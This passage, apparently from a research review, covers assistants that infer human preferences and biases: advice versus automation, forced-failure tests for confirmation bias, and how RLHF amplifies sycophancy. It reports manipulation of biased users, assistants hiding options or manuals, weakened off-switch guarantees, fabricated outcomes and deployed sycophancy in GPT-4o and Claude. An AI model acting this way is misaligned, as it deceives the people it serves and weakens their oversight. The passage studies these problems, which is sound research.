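A better assistant starts with a 50 percent probability that she has this habit. After the first refusal, the probability that she has the habit rises to 67 percent, and the probability that she enjoys museums is 37 percent. The assistant therefore has a reason to suggest a museum 300 metres from her route. She accepts, and the probabilities rise to 83 percent for the habit and 81 percent for enjoying museums. After one refusal and one acceptance, the first assistant would have treated them as cancelling out and returned to 50 percent for enjoying museums.

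The choice of suggestions matters as much as the model. An anchored tourist refuses every distant museum, even if she likes museums. If the better assistant had kept suggesting them, it would have become sure that she was anchored but learned nothing about whether she likes museums.

### Inferring tastes and biases from the response to advice

De Peuter and Kaski built an assistant that works this way. It keeps a joint belief over the reward function r and the bias settings d, and updates both whenever the person responds to a piece of advice a′:

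P_new(r, d) ∝ P(a | s, a′, r, d) × P_old(r, d)

They call this zero-shot assistance, because the assistant has never seen the person work on the problem before. To calculate the likelihood, they model how someone considers advice in two stages. First the person comes up with an idea of their own:

P(own idea is a) ∝ p(a) × exp(β₁ × Q(a))

Q(a) is the total reward the person expects after action a, and p(a) is how likely the action was before they considered its value. The person then compares this idea with the advice and switches with probability

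P(switch from a to a′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β₂ × (Q(a′) − Q(a))))

Biases enter through Q, because the person works out these values from their own limited or mistaken view of the problem. De Peuter and Kaski make β₂ larger than β₁ (ten times as large in their main experiment) because judging one suggestion is easier than searching through every option.

Suppose a person with β₁ = 1 and β₂ = 10 has two options, worth 1.2 and 1. Without advice, they choose the better one 55 percent of the time. This rises to 95 percent if the assistant recommends the better option, and falls only to 48 percent if it recommends the worse one, because people who already have the better idea usually keep it. An assistant that acted on the same mistaken belief without asking would choose the worse option every time. A mistaken assistant therefore does much less harm by giving advice than by acting on its own, as long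 as the person can recognise bad advice.

The assistant decides what to suggest by running hundreds of thousands of simulations. In each one, it draws an imaginary person, with tastes and biases, from its current beliefs and tries out a short sequence of advice on them. The simulations form a tree that branches with every suggestion and every response. People who respond differently end up on different branches, so the assistant can fit its follow-up advice to the people on each branch. It therefore weighs what a suggestion would reveal as well as its immediate benefit. De Peuter and Kaski adapted this search from a method that handled uncertainty about how the world works but assumed the reward function was known.

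### Day trips and inventories

In De Peuter and Kaski's first experiment, simulated tourists chose among 100 sights for a trip of up to 12 hours. Each tourist had favourite topics and a limit on what they would pay for admission. About half were anchored and refused to add any sight more than 500 metres from their current route. The researchers ran the experiment 75 times and measured the value of the trip against the number of times the tourist had to act or answer a question.

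They compared advice with an unassisted tourist and with three forms of automation. The first watched the tourist for a while, applied IRL and then planned the rest of the trip itself. The second learned from comparisons between trips before taking over. The third took over from the start but handed control back when it was unsure. From 18 interactions onward, tourists who received advice had significantly better trips than those in any other group. Advice was slower at first because every trip started empty and the tourist had to approve each addition. An assistant that could also edit the trip directly was ahead from 8 interactions onward.

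The assistant identified whether a tourist was anchored with 95 percent accuracy after two interactions. Knowing this began to matter once the attractive nearby sights had run out. After 11 interactions, the assistant did significantly better than one that assumed nobody was anchored and one that assumed everybody was.

De Peuter and Kaski attribute most of advice's advantage over automation to the tourists' ability to reject bad suggestions. All the methods assigned too much probability to slightly wrong reward functions, but only the automated ones applied their mistakes to the trip without giving the tourist a chance to reject them. Inferring the bias doesn't explain the advantage, because the IRL method also inferred biases, using the same model of the tourist.

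The second experiment simulated managers who decided how much of three products to make over 50 periods. Unsold stock cost money to store, and running out drove customers away. The managers planned for a single level of demand, equal to the average plus d standard deviations. A positive d made them optimists and a negative d made them pessimists. These are the average total rewards over 20 runs:

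| Kind of help | Total reward |
|---|---|
| None | 123.7 |
| Automation that sometimes hands back control | 163.1 |
| IRL, then automation | 165.6 |
| Advice and automation | 175.0 |
| Advice | 185.5 |
| Automation by an oracle that knows the reward function | 187.6 |

Advice came close to the oracle. Assistants that made a fixed assumption about the bias also did well, scoring 175.5 if they assumed none, 173.3 if they assumed pessimism and 179.9 if they assumed optimism. Inferring the bias scored about 10 points higher than ignoring it, out of a total gain of 62 over no help, so most of the benefit came from having a good adviser of any kind.

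These results show that joint inference works when the assistant's assumptions are nearly correct. De Peuter and Kaski simulated people using the assistant's own two-stage model and drew their tastes and biases from nearly the same priors as the assistant's. They specified the possible biases beforehand and did not test what happens when the model of the person is wrong, although they think a perfect model of a human is unlikely. If a tourist avoided every sight she had never heard of, this assistant would have to attribute her refusals to taste, price, anchoring or chance.

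A real tourist might also keep to nearby sights because she dislikes walking. An assistant that edited her trip to compensate for this supposed bias would be overriding her preference.

Advice is also safe only if people reject bad advice, and some biases make them accept it. De Peuter and Kaski warn that an assistant with an accurate model of someone could exploit that person's biases to weaken their control. For instance, it could lead the anchored tourist to a distant museum through stops that are each within 500 metres of the last. This would be kind if she loves museums, but the assistant would be manipulating her if it chose the route because the museum pays for visitors.

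### Proposals that are too hard to judge

People also reject good proposals because checking them takes too much effort. A programmer may turn down a sweeping rewrite that would improve the code and accept a small patch instead. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, model the probability of acceptance as

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ × (ΔV − ρ × g(distance))))

ΔV is how much the proposal would improve things by the person's own standards, and distance is how far it is from the current version. The function g turns distance into effort, ρ is how much that effort puts the person off, and κ is how decisively they respond. The assistant infers ρ, κ and the person's preferences together.

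The assistant learns most about ρ from proposals the person will probably reject. For example, suppose κ = 1, ρ = 0.5, the gain equals the distance, and the effort equals the distance squared. The person accepts half the time at a distance of 2, but the answer is most informative about ρ at a distance of about 3, where they accept only about 17 percent of the time. Nearer proposals take so little effort to check that ρ hardly affects the answer, and the person rejects proposals that are much farther away almost regardless of ρ.

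Zhu and colleagues used simulated people to test a planner that takes this into account. Each person had to reach a preferred end point through a series of proposals. When proposals were hard to evaluate, the planner succeeded in 51.5 percent of 200 runs, against 21.5 percent for an assistant that inferred the same things but looked only one step ahead. It had no advantage when proposals were easier to evaluate. Like the tourists, these simulated people responded as the assistant's model assumed, and the assistant had the right distance measure. Zhu and colleagues note that the right measure probably depends on the task. In programming, it may depend on how many other parts of the code a change affects.

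### Learning human errors from recorded play

Laidlaw and colleagues tried a different way to model the person in AssistanceZero, the Minecraft assistant from the first section. They recorded five people building houses over 18 sessions, with a human helper in half of the sessions. They then compared eight models of a human builder. Two were trained only to earn reward, including one that approximates Boltzmann rationality. Three imitated the recordings, and three combined imitation with a search for rewarding actions.

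| Model of the builder | Prediction error for people building alone | Share of house built in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Approximately Boltzmann-rational | 12.23 | 99% |
| Reward-seeking, with search | 6.85 | 100% |
| Best imitation model | 1.89 | 41% |
| Best combination of imitation and search | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | | 80% |

The reward-seeking models built much faster than people do and predicted people's actions badly. The imitation model predicted actions best, but its small errors accumulated and it built more slowly than people. The combined models came close to people on both measures. When Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant with each model and tested it with all the others, the combined models produced the best assistants and the reward-seeking models produced the worst.

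Even with a fixed model of the builder, the assistant has to plan without knowing which house the person wants. A standard reinforcement-learning method mostly learned to do nothing, because blocks it placed by guessing tended to be wrong. Its best version built 7 percent of the house. AssistanceZero uses a neural network to predict which block belongs at each location and what the person will do next, and a separate tree search to choose actions based on these predictions. It built 27 percent of the house.

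Sixteen people then built a house alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. On a five-point scale, they rated its helpfulness at 3.1, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the expert. This is rare evidence from real people that a learned model of human behaviour can support an assistance game.

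The study is less informative about biases. The recorded builders could see a transparent blueprint of the house, so Laidlaw and colleagues knew the goal and could treat any departure from it as an error. This is the known-reward assumption that helped Shah and colleagues learn a planner. The assistant can learn whatever mistakes those five people made without anyone specifying them, but it isn't given a new person's blueprint. If someone always built their walls one block too high and left them that way, the assistant would probably infer that they liked high walls.

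Laidlaw and colleagues suggest extending the method to chatbots. One language model would play a person with a task that the assistant can't see, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed it. But *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) found that assistant models simulate users poorly. They are cooperative and direct, while real users are indirect and often inconsistent. The paper introduces a model trained specifically to play the user, which spreads its request over several messages and stays in its role better. An assistant trained with overly helpful simulated users might never learn to doubt what real users ask for.

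### Guarantees that need a disciplined human

Theorists have also asked how well a person and an assistant can learn to cooperate over many rounds. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues analyse a game in which the person sees a new preference each round and acts, and the assistant sees only that action before responding. Even a small game, with ten possible preferences and five actions per player, has 5¹⁰ × 5⁵, or about 30 billion, possible policy pairs.

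Their algorithms find good policies quickly despite this. They measure regret against a fraction of the best possible total:

regret = (1 − 1/e) × (total reward of the best pair of policies) − (reward actually collected)

The fraction is about 63 percent because the assistant has to commit to one reply for each of the person's actions, and each additional reply adds less value once the others cover most of the person's needs. If a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is true, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction.

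Over T rounds, this regret grows at most in proportion to T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors. If the two players agree beforehand on a code that lets the person announce a new plan through a series of actions, the regret grows only in proportion to √T. After a million rounds, ignoring constants, the first rate corresponds to an average shortfall of about 0.03 per round and the second to about 0.001.

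These theorems require the person to follow a prescribed algorithm. In every round, they must use all their past preferences to work out which pair of policies to aim for, then follow their own policy from that pair. A person who keeps giving in to temptation doesn't meet this condition. The assistant also sees the true reward at the end of each round, so it never has to infer from behaviour alone whether an outcome was good. In practice, the person would usually have to supply that reward, and it would include any bias in how they judge outcomes.

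### When expected mistakes become a reason to take over

An assistant that expects a person to make mistakes may have reasons to limit what that person sees. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies games in which either player may be unable to see everything. The assistant has exactly the same goals as the person, but it sometimes does best by hiding information.

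They identify three reasons for this. An assistant that knows which versions of a program will work may hide the others from a list, because it has no other way to pass on what it knows. It may also misrepresent options to find out what someone prefers. If two computers differ only in a detail the person hardly cares about, the assistant can make them appear to differ in something important and see which one the person picks. These two reasons disappear if the assistant and the person can communicate freely and the person acts sensibly.

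The remaining reason is human error. Suppose someone has to choose between two settings for a command. One is worth nothing and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A full manual says which setting is better and by how much, while a short summary says only which is better. If the person makes Boltzmann choices with β = 1, the results are:

- With the summary, the better setting is worth 4 on average. The person picks it 98.2 percent of the time and earns 3.93.
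- With the manual, they pick the better setting 73.1 percent of the time when it is worth 1 and 99.9 percent of the time when it is worth 7. They earn 3.86 on average.

So the assistant withholds the manual. The loss from showing it comes entirely from the Boltzmann formula's assumption that people become careless when they know little is at stake. Emmons and colleagues explain the loss by saying that a long manual is easier to misread, but the calculation doesn't include length. Someone who picked the wrong setting 5 percent of the time, whatever the stakes, would earn 3.80 with or without the manual.

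Emmons and colleagues simulated a Boltzmann-rational person choosing among five products, with an assistant that could hide some of them. When the person chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four products, in effect making the choice itself, even though the person had information it lacked. As the person became more reliable, hiding that many led to worse results. The researchers did not test other models of error or real people.

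A similar trade-off determines whether an assistant should ask permission. Suppose an action will turn out to be worth either 1 or −1 to the person, who gives the right answer 90 percent of the time when asked. If the assistant thinks the action is good with probability p, acting without asking is worth 2p − 1 on average, and asking and following the answer is worth p − 0.1. It should ask until it is 90 percent sure the action is good. If it believes the person is right only 70 percent of the time, it should stop asking once it is 70 percent sure.

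In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove a general version of this. A machine always stays under the supervision of a perfectly rational person, but if the person makes mistakes, it does so only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about what the person wants. They also show that people choosing between options they can't compare will look error-prone, because they may answer differently each time. A machine could then take the absence of a preference as a reason to stop asking.

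These results complicate the earlier advice to guess a low β when in doubt. That guess is cautious if the machine only learns, but if it also acts, the guess can justify hiding options and not asking questions. *The Alignment Problem Under Partial Observability*, a University of California, Berkeley thesis, finds that limited observation also weakens earlier guarantees that an assistant will let people switch it off.

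### Would a trained model reason like this?

These arguments all concern a machine that keeps track of what the person might want and chooses its actions accordingly. Rohin Shah, who has worked on the theory of assistance games, considers them a very good framework, but his main reason for not pursuing them is that deep learning may not produce such a machine. Training searches for a program that performs well, and that program does the reasoning. Developers can check how it behaves on the training examples, but many different programs behave the same way on those examples, and some of them may not keep track of uncertainty about people's goals. Shah would be more enthusiastic if advanced AI were likely to come from explicit planning or search.

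AssistanceZero falls between the two. It uses explicit search during training, and part of its network predicts the person's goal in a form that researchers can read. But when Laidlaw and colleagues switched off the search after training and let the network choose actions directly, the assistant performed just as well. Its performance therefore does not prove that it still takes the person's possible goals into account when it chooses actions.

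## Testing for a bias by intervening

An observer who can't learn enough from a person's choices can change what happens after each choice and see how the person reacts. Biechy and colleagues studied when this reveals a bias that the observer couldn't detect from the choices alone. In their model, a person repeatedly picks from a set of options, each with a fixed probability of success that the person doesn't know. The person learns from the outcomes but may misperceive them. The observer sees only the choices.

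Suppose Carla opens one of two weather apps every morning. App A is right on 80 percent of days and app B on 50 percent. Carla doesn't know these rates, but she has a range of plausible rates in mind for each app. Each time, she draws one rate at random from each range, with more plausible rates more likely to be drawn, and opens the app with the higher draw. This rule, called Thompson sampling, makes her try both apps at first and settle on one as she becomes more certain.

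Biechy and colleagues give two reasons for hiding the outcomes from the observer. A deployed AI system often can't see whether a choice worked out well for someone, and if it relied on the person's own reports, it might reinforce the bias it was trying to detect. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already studied a robot that sees a person's choices but not their payoffs. They found that people who do better alone aren't always easier to help, because the robot can learn more about the payoffs from some ways of choosing than from others.

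### Why the choices can look identical

Suppose Carla always recognises a wrong forecast but overlooks half of the correct ones and counts those days as failures. She then records a success on 0.8 × 0.5 = 40 percent of her days with app A and 25 percent of her days with app B. Dan judges every forecast correctly, but his two apps are right on only 40 and 25 percent of days.

If Carla and Dan know nothing about the apps at the start, each opens A on the first day with probability ½. Whoever opens A records a success with probability 0.4. With a uniform prior, they then open A again with probability 2/3 after a recorded success and 1/3 after a recorded failure, so each repeats A with probability 0.4 × 2/3 + 0.6 × 1/3, or 47 percent. On each later day, if they have recorded the same history, they have the same beliefs, choice probabilities and chance of recording another success. Their choices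 therefore follow the same distribution, however long the observer watches.

Biechy and colleagues prove this for any number of options and any fixed distortion. Let μ be an option's true success rate, u the probability that the person perceives a success as a success, and v the probability that they perceive a failure as a success. The biased person behaves exactly like an unbiased one whose options have success rates

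ν = u × μ + v × (1 − μ)

A rule that correctly labels 70 percent of people like Carla as biased will also wrongly label 70 percent of people like Dan as biased. An observer who starts with even odds between the two will stay at even odds forever. The general impossibility theorem for goals and biases allowed any planner, but here the observer can't tell the two apart even while knowing exactly how the person learns and chooses.

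In simulations with 10,000 people of each type and up to 800 choices per person, two standard classifiers and the best possible decision rule were each correct 50 percent of the time. Qwen3-4B, a small language model that read the lists of choices, was also correct 50 percent of the time. The theorem predicts this result because the simulated people met its assumptions exactly.

An observer who knows the payoffs can tell the two types apart, as one did in the simulations. Anyone who looked up the apps' accuracy, for example, would soon see that Carla was underrating them. But for many choices, such as which film to watch or whose advice to follow, there is no such record to look up. It is also less clear that the person has made a mistake in those cases. The model assumes that the real outcome is what matters, but someone who didn't notice enjoying a film arguably didn't enjoy it.

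### When the confusion matters

The observer may not need to know whether Carla is biased if her choices still point to the better app. Subtracting the formula for one app from the formula for the other gives

ν(A) − ν(B) = (u − v) × (μ(A) − μ(B))

If u is greater than v, the person recognizes successes more often than they mistake failures for successes, so the ranking stays the same. Carla has u = 0.5 and v = 0, so she will still come to prefer app A. If u equals v, all options look equally good.

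If u is less than v, the ranking reverses. Suppose Carla misreads the apps' symbols and counts 30 percent of correct forecasts and 80 percent of wrong ones as correct. App A then seems right to her on 40 percent of days (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2), and app B on 55 percent. She settles on B, and a machine that relies on her choices will recommend B. The guarantee in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* for machines that copy a learner's last choice doesn't cover a lasting bias like hers.

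A bias can distort the strength of a preference even when it leaves the ranking unchanged. With u = 0.5 and v = 0, the real gap of 30 percentage points between the apps looks like 15. Suppose app A's price equals what 20 extra correct forecasts per 100 days are worth to Carla. The app is worth buying because it provides 30, but a machine that treats her perceived gap as the real one will advise against it.

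### The confirmation trap

Carla's distortion stays the same whatever she believes. Under confirmation bias, people discount evidence against what they already expect, so the distortion grows with their confidence. Biechy and colleagues assume that such a person always recognises a success but notices a failure with probability at most

C × (1 − m)^p

Here m is the success rate the person currently expects from the option, C is a positive constant and p is greater than 1.

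With C = 1 and p = 2, the values in the paper's main simulation of the trap, a person who starts out expecting an app to be right two thirds of the time notices its first failure with probability (1/3)², or 1 in 9. If they mistake it for a success, their expectation rises to 3/4 and their chance of noticing the next failure falls to 1 in 16, then 1 in 25, and so on. These chances shrink so fast that they add up to only about 0.39. Even if the app were wrong every day, someone who kept using it would have a two-thirds chance of never noticing a failure.

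The person must also stop trying the alternatives. Suppose they start out expecting another app to be right only a quarter of the time and think it very unlikely to be nearly perfect. Under Thompson sampling, their chance of trying it falls from 10 percent to about 0.2 percent after ten perceived successes with their favourite. They therefore have some chance of staying with the worse app forever. If they had thought the untried app might be almost perfect, they would have kept trying it now and then, which let people escape the worse app in the simulations.

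Biechy and colleagues simulated 4,000 people who all began by favouring the first of four options, which had success rates of 0.5, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. By round 1,000, biased people had accumulated 17 times as much regret as unbiased ones. By then they were losing about 0.3 per round, more than the 0.25 they would have lost by choosing at random. About 46 percent were stuck on their initial favourite, and others were stuck on the other poor options.

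Experiments with people support the general idea, though not this particular formula. Palminteri and colleagues reported in *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning* (2017) that people learn more from outcomes that favour the option they chose. According to *Social information creates self-fulfilling prophecies in judgments of pain* (2026), beliefs approach the truth more slowly if expectations only affect perception, but may never reach it if people also learn less from contradictory evidence.

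### Forcing failures

The observer can exploit the trap by deliberately making the favoured option fail. In the weather example, the observer replaces app A's forecast with a wrong one whenever Carla opens it. An unbiased person notices the failures and stops using the app. Someone with a strong confirmation bias mistakes the failures for successes, becomes even more confident in the app and keeps using it.

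In the main test, the person at first expects a success rate of 83 percent from the favoured option, and 33 and 38 percent from two others. After 16 forced failures, an unbiased person expects 23 percent from the favourite, while a biased person who has misread every failure expects 95 percent. The observer then watches one free choice and concludes that the person is biased if they pick the favourite again.

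Biechy and colleagues tested a version in which the observer also forces the person to keep using the option, and one in which the person can leave at any time. With forced use, the observer could tell the two types apart with 95 percent accuracy after 16 rounds. With free choice, this took 27 rounds, but an unbiased person suffered an average of 9.6 forced failures instead of 16.1 because they soon left. The proof for forced use guarantees 95 percent accuracy only after 260 rounds.

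These speeds apply to an extreme bias. The simulated people had C = 0.01 and p = 2, so at the start they noticed fewer than 3 failures in 10,000. Even the guarantee of 260 rounds requires a bias nearly this strong, since someone with these starting beliefs and p = 2 must notice no more than about 1 failure in 400 at first. The test still worked for somewhat weaker biases. For people who initially noticed about 8 percent of failures, it took 18 rounds with forced use and 34 with free choice. But for people who noticed 11 percent, the free-choice version did not reach 95 percent accuracy within 600 rounds. Each failure they notice lowers their confidence, which makes them notice more, so they soon behave like unbiased people. The free-choice version therefore misses some serious cases, because a person who overlooks nearly nine failures in ten at first is still badly biased.

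Forced failures can also be useless for detecting a fixed distortion. The Carla who overlooks half of all correct forecasts recognises every wrong one, as Dan does, so extra failures affect them in the same way. Biechy and colleagues prove that no schedule of forced failures can tell two such people apart. The proof doesn't cover forced successes, which in principle would affect the two differently because Carla would overlook half of them.

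| | Fixed distortion | Confirmation bias |
|---|---|---|
| Watching choices | Cannot reveal the bias | Nobody knows whether it can |
| Forcing failures | Useless if v = 0; effect unmeasured if v is above 0 | Reveals a strong enough bias |

The impossibility proof and the successful test therefore concern different biases. The results don't establish that detecting confirmation bias requires intervention, because watching alone might be enough. For fixed distortions, the unresolved case is also the most harmful one. The ranking can reverse only if v is greater than u, so v must be above 0. A person with v above 0 sometimes mistakes a forced failure for a success, which an unbiased person never does, so forced failures affect the two differently. Nobody has worked out how many rounds a test would need.

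Biechy and colleagues also suggest pooling the choices of many people who face the same options, which might reveal the real payoffs and leave only the ambiguous cases to test. But if the options can differ from person to person in any way at all, a biased population can still look exactly like an unbiased one.

Qwen3-4B was a poor judge even with records of the forced failures. Its verdicts were correct 68 percent of the time with forced use and 55 percent with free choice. Its confidence scores were more informative. In the best result, which came with forced use, it gave a randomly chosen biased person a higher score than a randomly chosen unbiased one 92 percent of the time.

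### People who fit neither model

The test compares two models that the observer has written down beforehand. In one, the person perceives every outcome correctly, and in the other, the person has confirmation bias but otherwise has the same beliefs and chooses in the same way. Someone who stays with an option after 16 failures may do so for a reason that neither model includes.

Habit is one likely reason a model might find a bias that isn't there. Sugawara and Katahira (2021), in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, simulated people who tended to repeat their choices regardless of the outcome. A model that allowed for biased learning but not for repetition wrongly showed a bias. They then ran an online experiment in which 143 people chose between two options and saw the results of both. People seemed to show a clear confirmation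 bias, but it disappeared once the model allowed for a tendency to repeat several earlier choices. Of two older datasets that seemed to show biased learning, only one still did. Sugawara and Katahira could see every outcome, but Biechy and colleagues' observer cannot.

Experience can also look like bias. An unbiased person who remembers 50 successes and 10 failures also expects a success rate of 83 percent. After 16 forced failures they still expect 50/76, or 66 percent, so they will usually stay. An observer who thinks this person remembers only a few past outcomes will call them biased. Biechy and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees hold only within the assumed models, and list risk preferences, strategic behaviour and changing goals among the other possible explanations.

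Correctly identifying a bias doesn't show that it is harmful. *Moderate confirmation bias enhances decision-making in groups of reinforcement-learning agents* (2024) describes research suggesting that confirmation bias can improve individual decisions. An assistant that removed every bias it detected could therefore make some people's choices worse.

### Asking about what the person overlooked

A robot can also resolve a misunderstanding by telling the person what it is unsure about. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give the example of someone teaching a robot arm to carry coffee. The person always keeps the mug upright but passes a laptop at varying distances. They may not care about the laptop, or they may have been concentrating on the mug. The robot uses the Boltzmann formula with a separate β for each feature of the path:

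P(path) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ × θᵢ × φᵢ(path))

φᵢ measures a feature, such as distance from the laptop, θᵢ is how much the person cares about it, and βᵢ is how much attention they paid to it. As in the ordinary formula, only the product counts, so the demonstrations can't separate indifference from inattention.

The robot looks for features that vary more across demonstrations than they would if the person were attending to them. A language model rules out features irrelevant to the task, such as the distance to an apple. The robot then says it is uncertain about the laptop and asks for new demonstrations that take the laptop into account.

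In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, new demonstrations after such an explanation raised the quality of the learned reward function by 0.021, on a scale where 1 is the full range of possible performance. Demonstrations without guidance lowered it by 0.018, and those given after watching the robot's current behaviour lowered it by 0.016. But the gain depended on the robot giving more weight to the named feature, on the assumption that people had concentrated on it after the explanation. Without this weighting, the explanation group's demonstrations lowered quality by 0.017, and when the researchers applied the weighting to every group, the groups didn't differ significantly. Explanations didn't reduce people's workload, and as many people preferred watching the robot as preferred the explanation.

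In Merker, Walker and Bobu's *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), the person chooses between two paths instead of giving new demonstrations. The robot keeps what it learned about the features the person attended to, discards what it inferred about the neglected ones, and picks the questions from which it expects to learn the most. In simulations, the reward learned after five questions was 13 percent better than with standard questioning. In a study with 12 people, targeting the questions better and explaining what to focus on each improved the result, and doing both worked best. The explanations also made the questions easier to answer.

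However, answers about the laptop alone don't show how to weigh it against the mug. In simulations where the person had neglected one feature, the explanations helped at first, but the learned reward got worse after more questions. Both studies with people gave the robot the correct neglected feature, so they tested the communication but not the diagnosis. The methods also address only inattention. Someone who pays attention to the mug but misjudges how easily it spills will make the same mistake in the new answers.

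### Consent and fabricated outcomes

Biechy and colleagues consider even 16 forced failures in a row far too disruptive for real use, since people would become frustrated or give up. Frustration would also make the result less reliable, because a biased person who quits looks unbiased. Biechy and colleagues say that observers should never fabricate outcomes, and that safe tests need consent, low stakes and counter-evidence that people can verify.

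Consent is hard to reconcile with this test. If Carla knows that some forecasts may be fake, she has good reason to ignore the failures, and an observer will then conclude that she is biased. Oregon State University's *Research Involving Deception* explains that misleading participants compromises their ability to give informed consent. The psychologists' ethics code reproduced by Open Textbooks for Hong Kong prohibits deception unless the researchers have determined that the value of the study justifies it.

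Researchers at the University of Zurich faced a similar conflict when they posted AI-written comments in a Reddit forum to test whether they changed people's views. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the researchers said disclosing their use of AI would have made the study unfeasible. Some accounts posed as a rape victim or a trauma counsellor. The forum's moderators filed a complaint, and the lead researcher received a formal warning, although the university considered the risks minimal and the insights important.

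A test with forced failures misleads people who have no bias. After 16 fake failures, they expect a good app to be right only 23 percent of the time, while a biased person who ignored the fakes may be closer to the truth. The observer would have to correct the false belief afterwards. According to guidance from Radford University, such a debriefing should repair the breach of consent and, as far as possible, the breach of trust.

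Acting on the diagnosis raises a further problem. Horter and colleagues, who give less weight to ratings that seem biased, ask what it means to recover a "true" preference that the person didn't express. They defend doing so only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. This restriction offers some protection against treating an unusual taste as a mistake, but it also excludes any bias psychologists haven't yet described.

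The observer could run the test honestly by showing Carla the apps' real accuracy records and seeing whether she changes her mind. But the observer would need those records, and in the simulations an observer who knew the payoffs could detect a fixed distortion just by watching.

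## Ratings and comparisons from people with unknown biases

People who rate a chatbot's answers pose the same problem as Carla and her weather apps. Developers see which answer a rater chose, but they usually have no record of which answer was better. They can therefore train the model on a habit that many raters share as if it were a judgement of quality. The best-studied result is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its users when it should correct them.

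### How a rater's bias reaches the model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains its chatbots. Developers take a model that has learned to predict text and fine-tune it on examples of good answers. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In RLHF, the signal comes from a reward model that developers fit to human comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula.

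Suppose a user has heard that people use only a tenth of their brains and asks how to unlock the rest. One answer explains that this is a myth, and the other praises the user's curiosity and suggests exercises. If raters choose the flattering answer 60 percent of the time, the reward model learns to score it ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, higher than the correct one.

Training then enlarges the difference. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the usual training objective, which rewards high scores but penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. The ideal solution is

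P_new(answer) ∝ P_start(answer) × exp(t × r(answer))

The formula has the same form as Boltzmann rationality, but the developers choose t, which determines how hard training pushes towards high scores. Suppose the starting model gives the flattering answer 20 percent of the time. Each unit of t multiplies the odds of flattery by 1.5, so the model flatters 27 percent of the time at t = 1, 65 percent at t = 5 and 94 percent at t = 10. If the raters had preferred the correct answer by the same 60 to 40, training at t = 10 would have cut flattery to 0.4 percent.

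Developers can also use a method called best-of-N, in which the model writes N answers and the one with the highest score is returned. In this example, the flattering answer wins whenever it appears, so with N = 10 the user gets it 89 percent of the time. The user would get it just as often if only 51 percent of raters had preferred it.

When there are more than two possible answers, training can make flattery either more or less common, even if most raters prefer it. Suppose there are ten flattering answers, which the starting model is equally likely to write, and one correct answer. Raters prefer each of nine flattering answers to the correct one 55% of the time, but they prefer the tenth, which is absurdly fawning, only 5% of the time. The average reward of the flattering answers is then 0.11 below that of the correct one. Shapira and colleagues prove that this average determines the effect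 of light training, so light training makes flattery rarer in this example. Heavier training makes it more common, because the model stops writing the absurd answer but still writes the other nine.

Shapira and colleagues also tested real reward models on factual questions where the user suggested a wrong answer or disputed a right one. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. Best-of-N made sycophancy more common on these prompts and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. This supports the last step of the argument, from reward to behaviour. They did not examine the human comparisons used to train these reward models, so the experiment doesn't show that biased raters caused the higher scores.

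### Evidence from chatbots and their raters

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reported sycophancy in all five assistants tested. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake 98 percent of the time when a user questioned its correct answers. To see whether raters encouraged this, the researchers had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset for 23 features, then used those features to predict which answer the rater had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors. But no single feature changed an answer's probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and the raters also favoured truthful answers.

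Sharma and colleagues then tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2, on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a sycophantic answer above a correction with no explanation 95 percent of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45 percent of the time. The sycophantic answers were unusually persuasive because the researchers had picked each one from 4,096 attempts. Reinforcement learning increased some forms of sycophancy, but the model was already sycophantic before that training began, so the ratings were at most part of the cause.

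The best-known case in a deployed system came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after completing the release. Among other changes, the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI published no experiment that separated the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

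The company's checks before the release had also relied on users' approval. A small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it, and the automated tests looked good, but none of the tests measured sycophancy. Someone who enjoys flattery will reward it in training and again in a trial of the finished model. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes earlier studies in which people rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality, trusted sycophantic models more and considered them less biased. Shapira and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that the problem is worst when people rate answers to their own questions, as ChatGPT's users do, because they may believe a misconception that the question contains.

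In its earlier statement *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help if users tire of flattery or later regret taking the advice, but not if they never learn that an answer was wrong.

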